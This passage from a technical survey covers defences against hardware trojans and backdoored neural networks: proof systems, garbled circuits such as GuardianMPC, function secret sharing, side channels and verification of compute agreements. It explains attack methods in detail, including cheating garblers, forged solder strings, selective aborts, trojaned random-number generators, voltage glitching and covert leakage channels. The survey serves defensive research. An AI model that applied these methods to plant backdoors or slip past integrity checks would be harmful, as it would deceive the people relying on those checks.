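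A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. *Sable*'s proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. These checks are fast enough for an audit but too slow for a car that has to act on a road sign.

FlashProve and *Sable* also differ in coverage. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. It can also check every token of a reply, but with a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely tokens. *Sable* covers every token in a reply, the random choices and the stopping rule. A proof wouldn't detect a trojan that changes a token outside its coverage.

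FlashProve's design was checked unusually carefully. FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. However, FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

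### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the overhead. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Until very recently, provers did not use tensor cores, the GPU units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The prover must also record every intermediate value and commit to many of them. For 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion numbers. These take up far more space than the GPU's memory has, so *Sable* processes one layer at a time and recomputes values it cannot store.

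Specialised hardware could help, and it would not have to be trustworthy, since soundness holds whatever the prover does. But speeding up one operation often makes another the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 representative accelerator designs. Only three had been tested on a machine-learning model or circuit, and all three tests used image networks.

One large part of the work is fixed, so it can be spread over more requests or tokens. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, but the commitment serves roughly 16 million requests. In Xia and colleagues' measurements of fine-tuning, the time to open the commitment to the weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew.

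### Exact proofs and approximate ones

Both *Sable* and FlashProve prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, because rounding differences would make exact proofs of ordinary floating-point arithmetic fail. This version is a slightly different model, and a provider has to serve it for the proof to match the reply. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals in tests of knowledge and arithmetic. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

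Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to prove the original floating-point calculation instead. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, and the proof checks a random sample of the work, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k checks find an error with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With 105 checks, a provider who did half the work wrongly would almost certainly fail. This is a sensible defence against substitutes that need less computation, since they change most of the calculation, but a poor one against a backdoor. If a trojan corrupts one of 10,000 blocks that each take the same amount of computation, 105 checks find it only about 1% of the time. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. With the standard settings, the verifier tolerates errors in just under half the work.

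The prototype is not fast either. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to make one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

### Proofs of training

An accelerator used for training could insert a backdoor into the model's weights, and the backdoor would still work when the model later ran on a sound chip. A proof that every training step was computed correctly would catch this. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) presents such a proof for back-propagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. The time needed to produce the proof grows in proportion to the size of the calculation, while the time needed to check it grows only with the logarithm of that size.

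For language models, existing systems mainly prove fine-tuning steps, which change a small set of added weights and leave the base model fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Another system, VFT, takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate.

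In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the finished model, an auditor chooses inputs, and the developer proves that the model reaches a claimed score on them, instead of proving each training step. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. For one 512-token input, the proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate timings of the individual operations, run on made-up numbers of the right size.

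This kind of audit gives little protection against backdoors, because a model with a backdoor scores well on ordinary inputs. A proof of every step would expose a chip that altered the weights during training, but not a backdoor that came from poisoned training data.

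## Secrecy and integrity together in GuardianMPC

A chip that proves its results has to read the model it runs. Garbling the network hides it from the chip, but the user then has to trust whoever garbled it. GuardianMPC combines a garbled processor, which hides the network, with a protocol that lets the user check the garbler's work. Hashemi and colleagues present this combination as a defence against backdoors, including those in hardware.

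In GuardianMPC, the adversary is the provider, who garbles the network for the user's device, so most of the protocol deals with the ways a garbler can cheat.

### How a garbler can cheat

Garbled gates look random, so a user who receives a garbled sign classifier cannot see what it computes. The provider could garble a version that classifies a stop sign with a patch on it as "right of way", or a circuit that leaks the user's input. Nielsen, Schneider and Trifiletti (2017), in *Constant Round Maliciously Secure 2PC with Function-independent Preprocessing using LEGO*, point out that if the user sends the result back, the garbler can choose a function whose result reveals the user's input.

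A cautious user might ask for several garbled copies and compare their outputs. The provider can then enter different weights in different copies, so the user also has to check that the inputs are consistent.

The garbler can also learn a secret from whether the user aborts. Through oblivious transfer, the user obtains the label for 0 or the label for 1 for each bit of the picture. Suppose the garbler offers a valid label for 0 and a useless string for 1. The user can then evaluate the circuit only if the bit is 0 and aborts otherwise, so the garbler learns the bit either way. If the garbler tries this on ten bits at once, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user notices nothing, in which case the garbler knows all ten.

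### Opening half the circuits

The standard defence against a wrong circuit is cut-and-choose. Suppose the garbler makes 40 garbled copies of the sign classifier, and the user picks 20 of them at random. The garbler reveals all the labels of those 20, and the user checks that each copy computes the agreed function. If any copy is wrong, the user stops. Otherwise, the user evaluates the other 20 and takes the majority answer.

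To change that answer, the garbler has to corrupt at least 11 of the 20 copies that the user evaluates. Its best plan is to corrupt exactly 11, because the user might open any additional one. The chance that the user opens none of the 11 is

20/40 × 19/39 × … × 10/30 ≈ 0.00007

or about 7 in 100,000. Cryptographers usually aim for 1 in 2⁴⁰, which is about one in a trillion. According to *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, the best earlier protocols sent 125 to 128 circuits to reach that level. The protocol in that paper needs only 40, because the garbler succeeds only if every evaluated circuit is wrong. If the user tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it, the garbler has to predict all 40 tosses.

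In the older protocols, the user takes the majority answer instead of aborting when the answers differ, because aborting could reveal a secret. For example, a garbler could build one copy of the circuit that fails only for bright pictures, then learn whether the user's picture is bright by watching whether the user aborts.

The copies greatly increase the method's already high overhead. A network with 2.9 million weights needs roughly 6 gigabytes of garbled tables per image, so 40 copies would need about 240 gigabytes. The parties also have to make sure that every copy receives the same inputs. In one earlier protocol, the number of commitments this required per input wire grew with the square of the number of copies.

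### Checking gates instead of circuits

*LEGO for Two-Party Secure Computation* (Nielsen and Orlandi, 2009) moved the check from whole circuits to single gates. The garbler makes a large pool of gates. The user opens a random sample to check it, then shuffles the remaining gates and joins them into a circuit. A few bad gates may pass the check, so each position in the circuit has a bucket of several gates that compute the same function.

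Suppose the circuit has a million positions, each with a bucket of four gates, and a bucket fails only if all four gates are bad. The garbler makes about 5.3 million gates, and the user opens each one with a probability of one in four, which leaves about four million. If the garbler corrupts four gates, there is a 32% chance that the user opens none of them, but the chance that all four then land in the same bucket is about 1 in 10¹⁹. Corrupting more gates makes it more likely that four land in the same bucket, but also that the user opens a bad one. Even with the best number of corrupted gates, about 15, the garbler would succeed less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts.

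Larger circuits need smaller buckets because the bad gates are spread over more buckets. Whole-circuit checking needs s copies, while LEGO needs a number proportional to s divided by the logarithm of the circuit's size.

GuardianMPC builds on TinyLEGO, a later version of LEGO that Nielsen and colleagues extended and implemented. TinyLEGO's buckets also contain wire authenticators, which accept either of a wire's two valid labels and reject any other string, without revealing which label they accepted. The original LEGO has a similar component that stores the hashes of the two labels in random order. A dishonest garbler could store one correct hash and one false one, so that the component fails only when the wire carries a 1. The protocols therefore check and replicate these components too.

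If a bucket produces two different valid labels for the same wire, the user can XOR them to get R, the secret string by which the two labels of every wire differ. With R, the user can recover the garbler's input and compute the correct answer directly. A provider that cheats in this way could therefore reveal its weights to the user.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the protocol on a 6,928-gate circuit for the AES cipher. For a single run, each bucket needed seven gates and six authenticators, and the main preparation took 14.94 megabytes. When the parties prepared 1,024 runs together, this fell to 6.42 megabytes per run, or about 930 bytes per gate. An honest garbler who uses half-gates needs 32 bytes per gate. At 930 bytes per gate, the network with 2.9 million weights would need about 170 gigabytes per image, or somewhat less, since its circuit is much larger than those tested and the data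 needed per gate falls as more gates are prepared together.

### Soldering gates together

The gates in the pool have unrelated labels, so the user needs a way to turn the output label of one gate into an input label of the next. LEGO researchers call this soldering. In the versions that use free-XOR, it takes one extra string per connection. If C₀ is the label for 0 on the output wire and A₀ is the label for 0 on the next gate's input wire, the garbler supplies

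S = C₀ ⊕ A₀

With four-bit labels, R might be 1011 and the other values as follows.

| | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output wire of the first gate | C₀ = 0110 | C₁ = 1101 |
| Input wire of the second gate | A₀ = 1110 | A₁ = 0101 |

Here S is 0110 ⊕ 1110 = 1000. An evaluator that holds C₁ computes 1101 ⊕ 1000 = 0101, which is A₁. An evaluator that holds C₀ gets A₀ in the same way, and neither can tell which bit its label represents.

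If the garbler supplied 0011 as a false S, C₀ would turn into A₁ and C₁ into A₀. The authenticators would accept both because they are valid labels, but the connection would invert every bit. The garbler could use this to build a backdoor out of correct gates.

Commitments, which fix a value without revealing it, prevent this. The garbler commits to the label for 0 on every wire before the user chooses which gates to open. The commitments in LEGO are homomorphic, so the garbler can later open the XOR of two committed labels without opening either one. The user therefore receives the true S and learns nothing else about C₀ or A₀.

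The original LEGO used public-key operations for this, which made it slow. In the version that Nielsen and colleagues implemented, the garbler stretches each 128-bit label into a 312-bit codeword and splits each bit into two random shares. The user has already obtained one of the two shares at each position through oblivious transfer, and the garbler doesn't know which. Codewords of different labels differ in at least 41 positions. To open a false label, the garbler would have to change a share at each of those positions and hit only shares that the user doesn't hold. The chance of this is at most 1 in 2⁴¹. The XOR of two codewords is also a codeword, so the same check works for S. In large batches, each commitment took less than a microsecond.

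### Aborts that reveal nothing

Commitments also stop the attack in which the garbler offers one valid label and one useless string. An older remedy encodes the user's input so that a few stolen bits reveal nothing, but this lengthens the input, and one version would expand the traffic-sign picture from 960,000 bits to 4.8 million. Nielsen and colleagues avoid this expansion with a few extra steps for each bit.

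1. Before the picture exists, the garbler has two random strings, r₀ and r₁ = r₀ ⊕ R. The user picks a random bit b and obtains r_b by oblivious transfer. The garbler commits to r₀ and R.
2. When the picture arrives, the user sends e = y ⊕ b, where y is the real bit. This does not reveal y, because b is random.
3. The garbler opens the commitment to D = A₀ ⊕ r_e.
4. The user computes D ⊕ r_b. The result is A₀ if y is 0 and A₁ if y is 1.

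If the garbler commits to a false r₀, the user gets an invalid label and stops, whether y is 0 or 1, so the garbler learns nothing. The garbler could instead commit to r₁ in place of r₀, which would swap the two labels and flip the user's bit. The protocol prevents this by ensuring that R ends in 1. The two labels of every wire then end in different bits, so the user can check that the label matches y.

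### GuardianMPC step by step

TinyLEGO hides the parties' inputs, but both parties know the circuit. Hashemi and colleagues wanted to hide the network as well, so they used TinyLEGO to build a garbled processor and made the network its secret program. They describe GuardianMPC as the first LEGO protocol to support private function evaluation.

1. The provider compiles the network from C or C++ into MIPS instructions.
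2. The provider garbles the instructions and the weights.
3. The provider makes several copies of the processor core and garbles each one with different random labels. The number of copies depends on the level of security the designer wants.
4. The user's device stores the garbled instructions and inputs in its own memory. A scheduler on the device fetches them from there, which avoids most of the exchanges that HWGN2 needed in its one-instruction mode.
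5. The provider commits to the wires. The user picks a random subset of the cores, and the provider opens them. The user checks the tables of the AND gates and tests the wire authenticators.
6. If the opened cores pass, the parties solder the unopened ones into a single protected core.
7. The user obtains labels for the picture by oblivious transfer. An FPGA runs the garbled program, and the user's side decodes the result with keys from the provider.

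With the usual setting, the chance that a wrong core passes the check is about one in a trillion.

The processor suits LEGO well. In LEGO, the parties can make and check gates before they know what circuit they will build, and the processor's circuit stays the same whatever network it runs. The parties can therefore do most of the work in advance and in parallel.

GuardianMPC can also train a network, but then it does not garble the instructions. The user sends the provider a description of the network, including its layers and activation functions, so both parties know the architecture. Only the training data and weights need to stay secret, and ordinary secure function evaluation is enough for that. A trojan in a chip that ran the training program could read the architecture and follow each step, but it could not read the values.

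Hashemi and colleagues do not make clear which party garbles and which evaluates during training. They name the provider's server as the garbler, but also say that it runs the garbled core and cannot read the updated weights. A garbler knows both labels of every wire it made, so a server that also evaluated the circuit could read everything. The training data stays secret only if one party garbles and another evaluates.

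### What the tests measured

Hashemi and colleagues tested inference on four small networks. Three recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, and one classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10. The garbler was a server with 16 processor cores, and the evaluator was an Artix-7 FPGA on the same local network. TinyLEGO ran in software.

| Network | Evaluation step against TinyLEGO | Total online time |
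|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, MNIST | 13.44 times faster | Longer than TinyLEGO's, which was 149 times that of unprotected hardware |
| One hidden layer of 128 neurons, MNIST | 12.41 times faster | 6% longer than MiniONN's |
| Seven-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 6.17 times faster | 21.3 times that of unprotected hardware; longer than TinyLEGO's and MiniONN's |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network, MNIST | 6.52 times faster | 21.4 times that of unprotected hardware; 1.46 times faster than TinyGarble2 |

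MiniONN is an earlier system that assumes semi-honest parties, and TinyGarble2 is a software system for garbled circuits.

GuardianMPC's best-known result, a 13.44-fold speed-up, applies only to evaluating the core. Hashemi and colleagues' abstract describes it as a speed-up of the online phase, when the user is waiting, but that phase also includes checking and assembling the core. On the same network, the whole online phase took longer than TinyLEGO's. Part of the speed-up also comes from comparing an FPGA with software.

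A slowdown of about 21 times is far smaller than the average factor of 198,000 that Mo and colleagues found for garbled circuits. But it excludes the preparation, and the unprotected version also ran on an FPGA, which may be much slower than a commercial accelerator. The slowdown also depends heavily on the network, as the first row of the table shows.

Hashemi and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons for 15 passes through the data. The online phase took 875 seconds, compared with 4,239.7 for SecureML, an earlier system that assumes semi-honest parties. The researchers attribute the difference to sending the data in small batches over a fast local network, although SecureML's figure is also for a local network.

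GuardianMPC's shorter online phase required more preparation, which took 1.26 times as long as SecureML's, and its total time was 1.25 times as long. Both ratios can be correct only if GuardianMPC's preparation took about three days or more, compared with less than 15 minutes online.

GuardianMPC matched the accuracy of ordinary training. It uses floating-point numbers and the original activation functions, whereas SecureML rounds its numbers and approximates some functions. SecureML loses accuracy at low precision. GuardianMPC therefore has an advantage for users who want exactly the model that ordinary training would produce.

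The researchers measured time and accuracy but did not insert a backdoor into a model, a garbled core or a chip to see whether the checks would catch it. They also did not test a transformer. They expect GuardianMPC to work on larger networks, but with longer preparation and more data to send.

### Matching backdoors to cheating garblers

The case for GuardianMPC as a backdoor defence rests on treating backdoor insertion as a form of cheating by a malicious garbler. Hashemi and colleagues equate changing a model's weights with giving inconsistent inputs, since the weights are the garbler's input, and adding a backdoor to the architecture with garbling a wrong circuit. Protocols that stop malicious garblers should therefore stop backdoors too.

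Comparing copies of the circuit does not detect a wrong weight if the provider enters it consistently. If the agreed network has a weight of 4 and the provider enters 9 in every copy, the copies agree and the check finds nothing. In LEGO, the user evaluates only one circuit, so there are no copies to compare. The authenticators check that each input label is one of the two valid ones, but the labels that encode 9 are as valid as those that encode 4.

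For architectures, the comparison holds when the user knows the circuit. In TinyLEGO, the user knows which gates the soldering connects, so a provider who added a hidden branch to the network would have to ask for solderings that don't belong to the agreed circuit. In GuardianMPC's inference mode, the user checks the processor, but the network is a secret program that runs on it. A processor that passes every test will run a backdoored program as correctly as a clean one. Hashemi and colleagues claim that GuardianMPC stops architectural backdoors in pre-trained models and that TinyLEGO does not. Against a dishonest provider, the opposite seems closer to the truth, because GuardianMPC hides the architecture from the user, who would have to notice the change.

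Private function evaluation hides the function from the evaluator, but the adversary here is the garbler. That is the provider, which chose the weights and made all the labels, so it has nothing to decrypt. GuardianMPC's argument that an adversary cannot tamper with a function it cannot see therefore does not help in this case.

The argument works better if an honest publisher garbles the network and the attacker handles it only on its way to the user. This attacker has no labels and cannot make a targeted change. But in the attack that Hashemi and colleagues describe, the provider adds the backdoor before garbling, so the protocol computes the backdoored network correctly.

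If the provider instead alters a gate or a connection after the user has validated the network, the checks will almost certainly detect the change. Altered weights are harder to detect because the provider has to garble everything again for the next picture, and the new labels could represent different weights from the old ones.

Soldering could close this gap. The provider would open the XOR of the old and new labels for 0 on each weight wire, and the user would convert the old labels instead of accepting new ones. Nielsen and colleagues' protocol was designed to let later computations use earlier results in this way. Hashemi and colleagues do not describe such a link between runs.

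A user who wants a particular published network could have the garbled processor also compute the network's hash, then compare it with a fingerprint from a trusted source. The weights would stay hidden. SHA-256, a common hash function, processes 64 bytes at a time, so hashing 2.9 million eight-bit weights takes about 45,000 steps. At the speeds Nielsen and colleagues measured for a directly garbled SHA-256 circuit, this would add about 48 seconds online and two and a half hours of preparation. A garbled processor would probably take longer.

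The claim about outsourced training is the most convincing, provided the garbler and the evaluator are separate parties. The user supplies the data and both parties know the program, so a provider cannot insert a backdoor into the weights by computing the updates wrongly. The user still has to make sure the starting weights are random. If the provider chose them, it could start from a backdoored network, and ordinary training may not remove the backdoor.

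### When the evaluator is the suspect

In the car, the model owner's computer garbles the network, and the accelerator is the part that may contain a backdoor. Private function evaluation hides the network from the accelerator, as intended, but cut-and-choose adds no protection because it guards only against the garbler. A car maker who trusts the garbler could omit cut-and-choose and avoid most of the extra data.

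Whether the chip can forge an answer depends on who decodes the output. The original LEGO protocol prevents forgery because the evaluator returns the whole output label to the garbler, who decodes the bit from it. In the version by Nielsen and colleagues, the evaluator reads the answer from the label's last bit. GuardianMPC's evaluator also decodes its own result, so a trojan in the evaluator could report any answer, as one could in HWGN2.

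As with HWGN2, the remedy is to have a trusted component do the decoding. If the garbler might also be compromised, that component would have to check the opened gates too, because a trojan could otherwise approve a bad core.

Hashemi and colleagues classify hardware backdoors as architectural backdoors and cite the traffic-sign attack. They argue that garbling protects the network's logic even from an insider who has access to the chip's design. This is plausible for secrecy, although the arithmetic unit may leak information in HWGN2's processor design, which GuardianMPC reuses. The argument does not extend to integrity, because the insider can alter the part that reports the answer.

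Even with a trusted component for decoding and checking, the scheme would fail if the provider and the chip maker worked together, because two-party protocols assume that at most one side cheats. The provider could give the trojan both labels for every output wire, and the trojan could then return either label.

### Other protocols that tolerate cheating

Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, describe a protocol that guards against a dishonest garbler with only one garbled circuit, as an alternative to cut-and-choose. The two parties first create authenticated random data together, without knowing the function, and then use it to build the circuit. Neither party alone knows how the rows of a garbled table are shuffled, so a dishonest garbler cannot target a particular secret value by corrupting a row.

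In *FANNG-MPC*, Aaraj, Aly and colleagues consider cut-and-choose too inefficient for practical use with XONN, an earlier system for garbled neural networks. Their framework uses garbled circuits mainly for comparisons and multiplies numbers that the parties have split into authenticated random shares. It can run VGG16, a far larger network than any in the GuardianMPC tests. The model owner's secret input is the network's parameters, so the framework is not designed to hide the architecture.

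Any of these protocols can also hide the function if the parties use it to run a universal circuit or a garbled processor. This gives actively secure private function evaluation, in which neither party gains anything by deviating from the protocol. Universal circuits are large, so at TinyLEGO's 930 bytes per gate, a function of a million gates would need 56 to 93 gigabytes.

Active security is also narrower here than its name suggests, because the function is the owner's input and the owner may enter any function. Every protocol of this kind therefore shares GuardianMPC's difficulty with pre-trained models, unless the parties check the function against a published fingerprint.

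Function secret sharing splits a function into two keys, one for each of two servers. Each key reveals nothing about the function except its general type. Both servers evaluate their keys on the same input, and their results add up to the true value. Suppose the function is 7 at position 2 and 0 at positions 0, 1 and 3. If we keep only the last digit of each sum, one server could hold the values 3, 8, 1, 6 and the other 7, 2, 6, 4. Each list looks random, but the sums are 0, 0, 7, 0. Real keys are much shorter than such lists.

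In private inference, the hidden functions are small steps such as ReLU or a table lookup, shifted by a secret random amount. The shift hides the values that pass through each step but not the network that connects the steps, so the method provides less function secrecy than its name implies.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (October 2026) describes VIGOR-DFA, a design that protects this method when one of the two servers has a malicious host processor or GPU. A small trusted module beside each GPU's cache creates the keys, checks the GPU's work and releases a result only if the check passes. The protocol stops eight of the ten kinds of attack listed in the paper, including altered shares, reused one-time keys and data that the host swaps after a check. It doesn't stop a party from substituting a different input, so a provider could enter backdoored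 weights. It also doesn't stop a host from withholding results, even selectively.

Running BERT-Base, a language model, takes an estimated 3.83 seconds with these protections and 1.42 seconds in the semi-honest version. A comparable malicious-secure system that gets its keys from an outside dealer would take 43.9 seconds, most of it spent distributing 37.6 gigabytes of material. These figures come from a performance model that the researchers calibrated on the earlier design, not from a working chip.

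The modules must be trustworthy, and they can read the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that, once a module knows this much, function secret sharing adds no formal secrecy over letting the module compute the step directly. In their model, direct computation would even be slightly faster, at 3.82 seconds. The design suits an operator who fears a hacked driver or operating system. It offers little against a dishonest foundry, which could alter both the GPU and the module because the module sits next to the GPU's cache.

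## What must still be trusted

The modules in VIGOR-DFA must be sound because they create the keys and check the results. Every other defence against a suspect accelerator also depends on some part that works as intended. The table lists that part for each method and the damage a trojan there could do.

| Method | Part that must be sound | What a trojan in that part could do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | The accelerator itself | Replace weights after decryption and sign the wrong result |
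| Logic locking | The memory that stores the key | Leak the key, which unlocks the full circuit |
| Shuffling | The circuit that shuffles data and restores its order | Pass the true order to another trojan |
| Homomorphic encryption | The chip that holds the secret key | Read the picture and report any answer |
| Garbled circuit | The garbler | Garble a different network, or give the accelerator both labels of every output |
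| Garbled circuit | The part that compares output labels | Report any answer |
| Cut-and-choose, as in GuardianMPC | The user's part that checks gates and decodes the result | Approve bad gates or report any answer |
| Duplicate accelerators | At least one accelerator, and the part that compares answers | Make both accelerators agree on "right of way", or ignore a mismatch |
| Freivalds' test and Slalom | The verifier and its source of random numbers | Reveal the numbers, so that the accelerator can prepare an error that passes |
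| Proofs | The verifier and its source of random numbers | Accept a false proof |
| Every integrity check | The source of the model or its fingerprint | Supply a backdoored model that then passes |

A trojan in the source of random numbers is especially hard to detect. It could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key that the attacker has also built into the accelerator. The results would pass any practical statistical test, but the accelerator could compute each one in advance. It could then choose errors that Freivalds' test misses, or work out both labels of every wire in a garbled circuit.

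One remedy is to XOR the outputs of random number generators from different makers. The result is unpredictable if at least one generator is sound and the others cannot read its output before producing their own. Some proof systems use a hash of the prover's messages as the random number, so they don't need the verifier's generator. But the chip can then try many false proofs in private before it sends one. If each false proof has a 1 in 900,000 chance of passing, which was already doubtful security against a single attempt, a chip that can make a million attempts would probably find one that passes.

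### Why the trusted part should be small

A small verifier is easier to inspect and seal than an accelerator. The top two of the four security levels in FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, require a strong enclosure and a device that erases its secrets or shuts down when tampering is detected. The overhead of this protection grows with the chip's area, so most devices at these levels are small, such as security cards and USB drives.

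*Establishing Cooperative Computation with Hardware Embassies* (Glova, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sealed computer of about this kind, called an embassy. A client loads it with a key, ships it to a data centre and connects it to an untrusted server there. The two machines then run protocols such as garbled circuits over the local network. Even with an embassy five times slower than the client's own computer, common tasks ran three times faster on average, because the messages no longer had to travel long distances. In the neural-network test, the server had the model unencrypted, so the embassy protected the client's data but not the model.

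Large accelerators are harder to check independently. CENSUS, a security consultancy, tested the H100's attestation on cloud machines and found that outsiders could not verify some of the firmware that the attestation depends on.

### Measuring and disturbing an encrypted computation

Security proofs for encrypted computation usually cover the data that a chip receives and sends, not its power consumption or its behaviour under a laser. Ganji (2025), one of the researchers behind GuardianMPC, warned in a short talk, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, that physical attacks therefore remain possible despite encryption. A laser fault could still reveal something about a user's encrypted data, and someone who measures a chip's signals could extract the weights it applies to that data.

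Ganji added that suitable cryptography can stop some of these attacks with high but manageable overhead, though the talk gave no measurements. HWGN2, which her group helped develop, passed a standard leakage test. This supports her claim for attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, but the test did not involve laser faults.

The weights can leak because a chip that multiplies an encrypted picture by an unencrypted weight has that weight on its wires. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 takes energy. If eight wires start at 0, loading the weight 255 changes all of them, while loading the weight 1 changes only one. An attacker who averages thousands of recordings may be able to see the difference in energy use.

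Masking hides it by splitting each secret bit a into two random shares, a₁ and a₂, with a = a₁ ⊕ a₂. Either share alone reveals nothing. An XOR gate then takes twice the work, and an AND gate takes four ANDs instead of one:

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The circuit needs fresh random bits to keep the shares of the result independent. With n shares, the number of ANDs rises to n². More shares make outside measurements much harder to use, but a trojan on the chip can read all the shares and combine them.

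A fault can reveal a bit through its effect on the answer. If an attacker uses a laser to force a wire to 0, nothing changes unless the wire carried 1, in which case the car gets a different answer or rejects the result, as in the selective aborts described earlier. On a garbled accelerator, the attacker does not know what a label stands for, so the trusted part that selects the input labels is a better target, since it handles the unencrypted picture.

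A fault can also make a check pass when it should fail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on adding security hardware to AI accelerators, describes how an attacker can do this when a chip starts up. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. An attacker could use the same method on the verifier's final decision to accept or reject an answer.

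A common defence is to repeat the sensitive step several times and check that the results agree. Repeating a single comparison adds almost no work, whereas running the whole network twice doubles it.

An enclosure can keep the attacker's tools away from the chip. In one design, a fine conductor runs through the walls, and sensors detect any change in its electrical properties. Other sensors measure light, temperature or voltage, but Glova and colleagues note that no single technique catches every kind of tampering. The enclosure must also let heat out, and an Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard, and they think state attackers could probably break even the best current enclosures.

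### Leaks that a trojan creates

A trojan can make its own signal instead of relying on accidental ones. It could send a 1 by switching on idle circuitry to draw a burst of power, or by delaying a result slightly. Function secrecy limits the damage, since an accelerator that has only garbled weights has nothing readable to send.

A trojan in the trusted part is more dangerous because it could leak keys, which are short. At one bit per picture and 30 pictures a second, a 128-bit key would leak in just over four seconds, while VGG16's weights would take 14 months. In Slalom, an accelerator that received the secret list, or the key used to generate it, could forge results that pass the check.

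To block timing signals, a separate buffer can hold every result until a fixed deadline, so the car always waits as long as the slowest result takes. Filters, separate power supplies and added electrical noise weaken power signals. The same protections are needed between the verifier and the accelerator, because Zebra's guarantee fails if the accelerator, acting as the prover, can obtain the verifier's random numbers early.

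It is hard to remove every hidden channel. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers limiting leakage to below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating it. A limit of one kilobit per second can protect a large language model, because sending 32 billion eight-bit weights would take about eight years. VGG16, a smaller model, would take 13 days. The limit can't protect a 128-bit key, which would take about an eighth of a second to send.

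### A chip that stops answering

An integrity check cannot produce a result if the chip doesn't return one. A trojan with a clock could stop the accelerators in a whole series of cars on the same morning, even if the cars hid the neural network and every image from the accelerators.

The trusted part of the car therefore needs a timer, and it must treat a late answer as a failed check. With a deadline of a tenth of a second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres before it reacts. The car must also distinguish "no answer" from "no sign". If it carried on at full speed whenever the classifier failed to respond, an attacker could make it pass a stop sign without forging a result.

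Slowing down and alerting the driver needs little extra hardware, but it does not help if the attacker wanted to stop the cars. A spare accelerator can keep them running at roughly double the hardware cost. The spare has to have a different design and come from a different factory, because a copy of the first chip could stop on the same date. A small spare running a simpler network would cost less, but would probably misread more signs.

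Petrie and Aarne suggest that data centres include spare accelerators in sealed enclosures, where nobody can replace a broken chip. The spares are most useful when the chips connect through central switches, because in a grid like that of Google's TPUs, one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

### When two parties share no trusted chip

The car maker can choose a verifier that it trusts, but two rival states checking an agreement on AI may not be able to. Suppose they have agreed to run only models from an approved list. The inspected state, which is the prover, fears that the other side's equipment will steal its models, while the inspecting state, which is the verifier, fears that the prover's equipment will falsify the records.

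Cankaya advises against trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust. Researchers have made trojans by changing only the silicon's doping, the impurities added to control its electrical properties, without adding gates or changing the layout. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's design lets each side use its own chips and compare the results:

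1. Simple devices without software copy the network traffic of a group of accelerators. They send only hashes of it to the verifier, and the prover keeps the traffic.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching traffic into a sealed audit area inside its own data centre.
3. At least three small computer clusters check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the work. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.
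4. If the clusters agree, a minimal verdict leaves the area. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibres that copy a light signal. The prover's equipment converts each outgoing signal from light to electricity and back, which removes messages hidden in the light, and it can also change the signal's timing. A fibre splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the prover did not alter the message.

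Rerunning a language model takes a fast accelerator, which is too complex to trust. Each cluster therefore combines a minimal trusted part, the instructor, with an untrusted accelerator, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the model and the input but withholds the prover's claimed output, so that the executor cannot simply copy it. The instructor then compares the claimed output with the executor's result.

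As with duplicate chips, this does not help if the executor and the original accelerator have the same trojan. Cankaya wants the trusted parts to come from different designs and supply chains, but allows the executor to be the same kind of chip as the original. Executors from different makers would reduce the risk.

Random sampling is much better at catching frequent cheating than at catching a backdoor that acts once. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.03%. Cankaya relies on deterrence, since a single failed check exposes a state that wants to cheat in secret.

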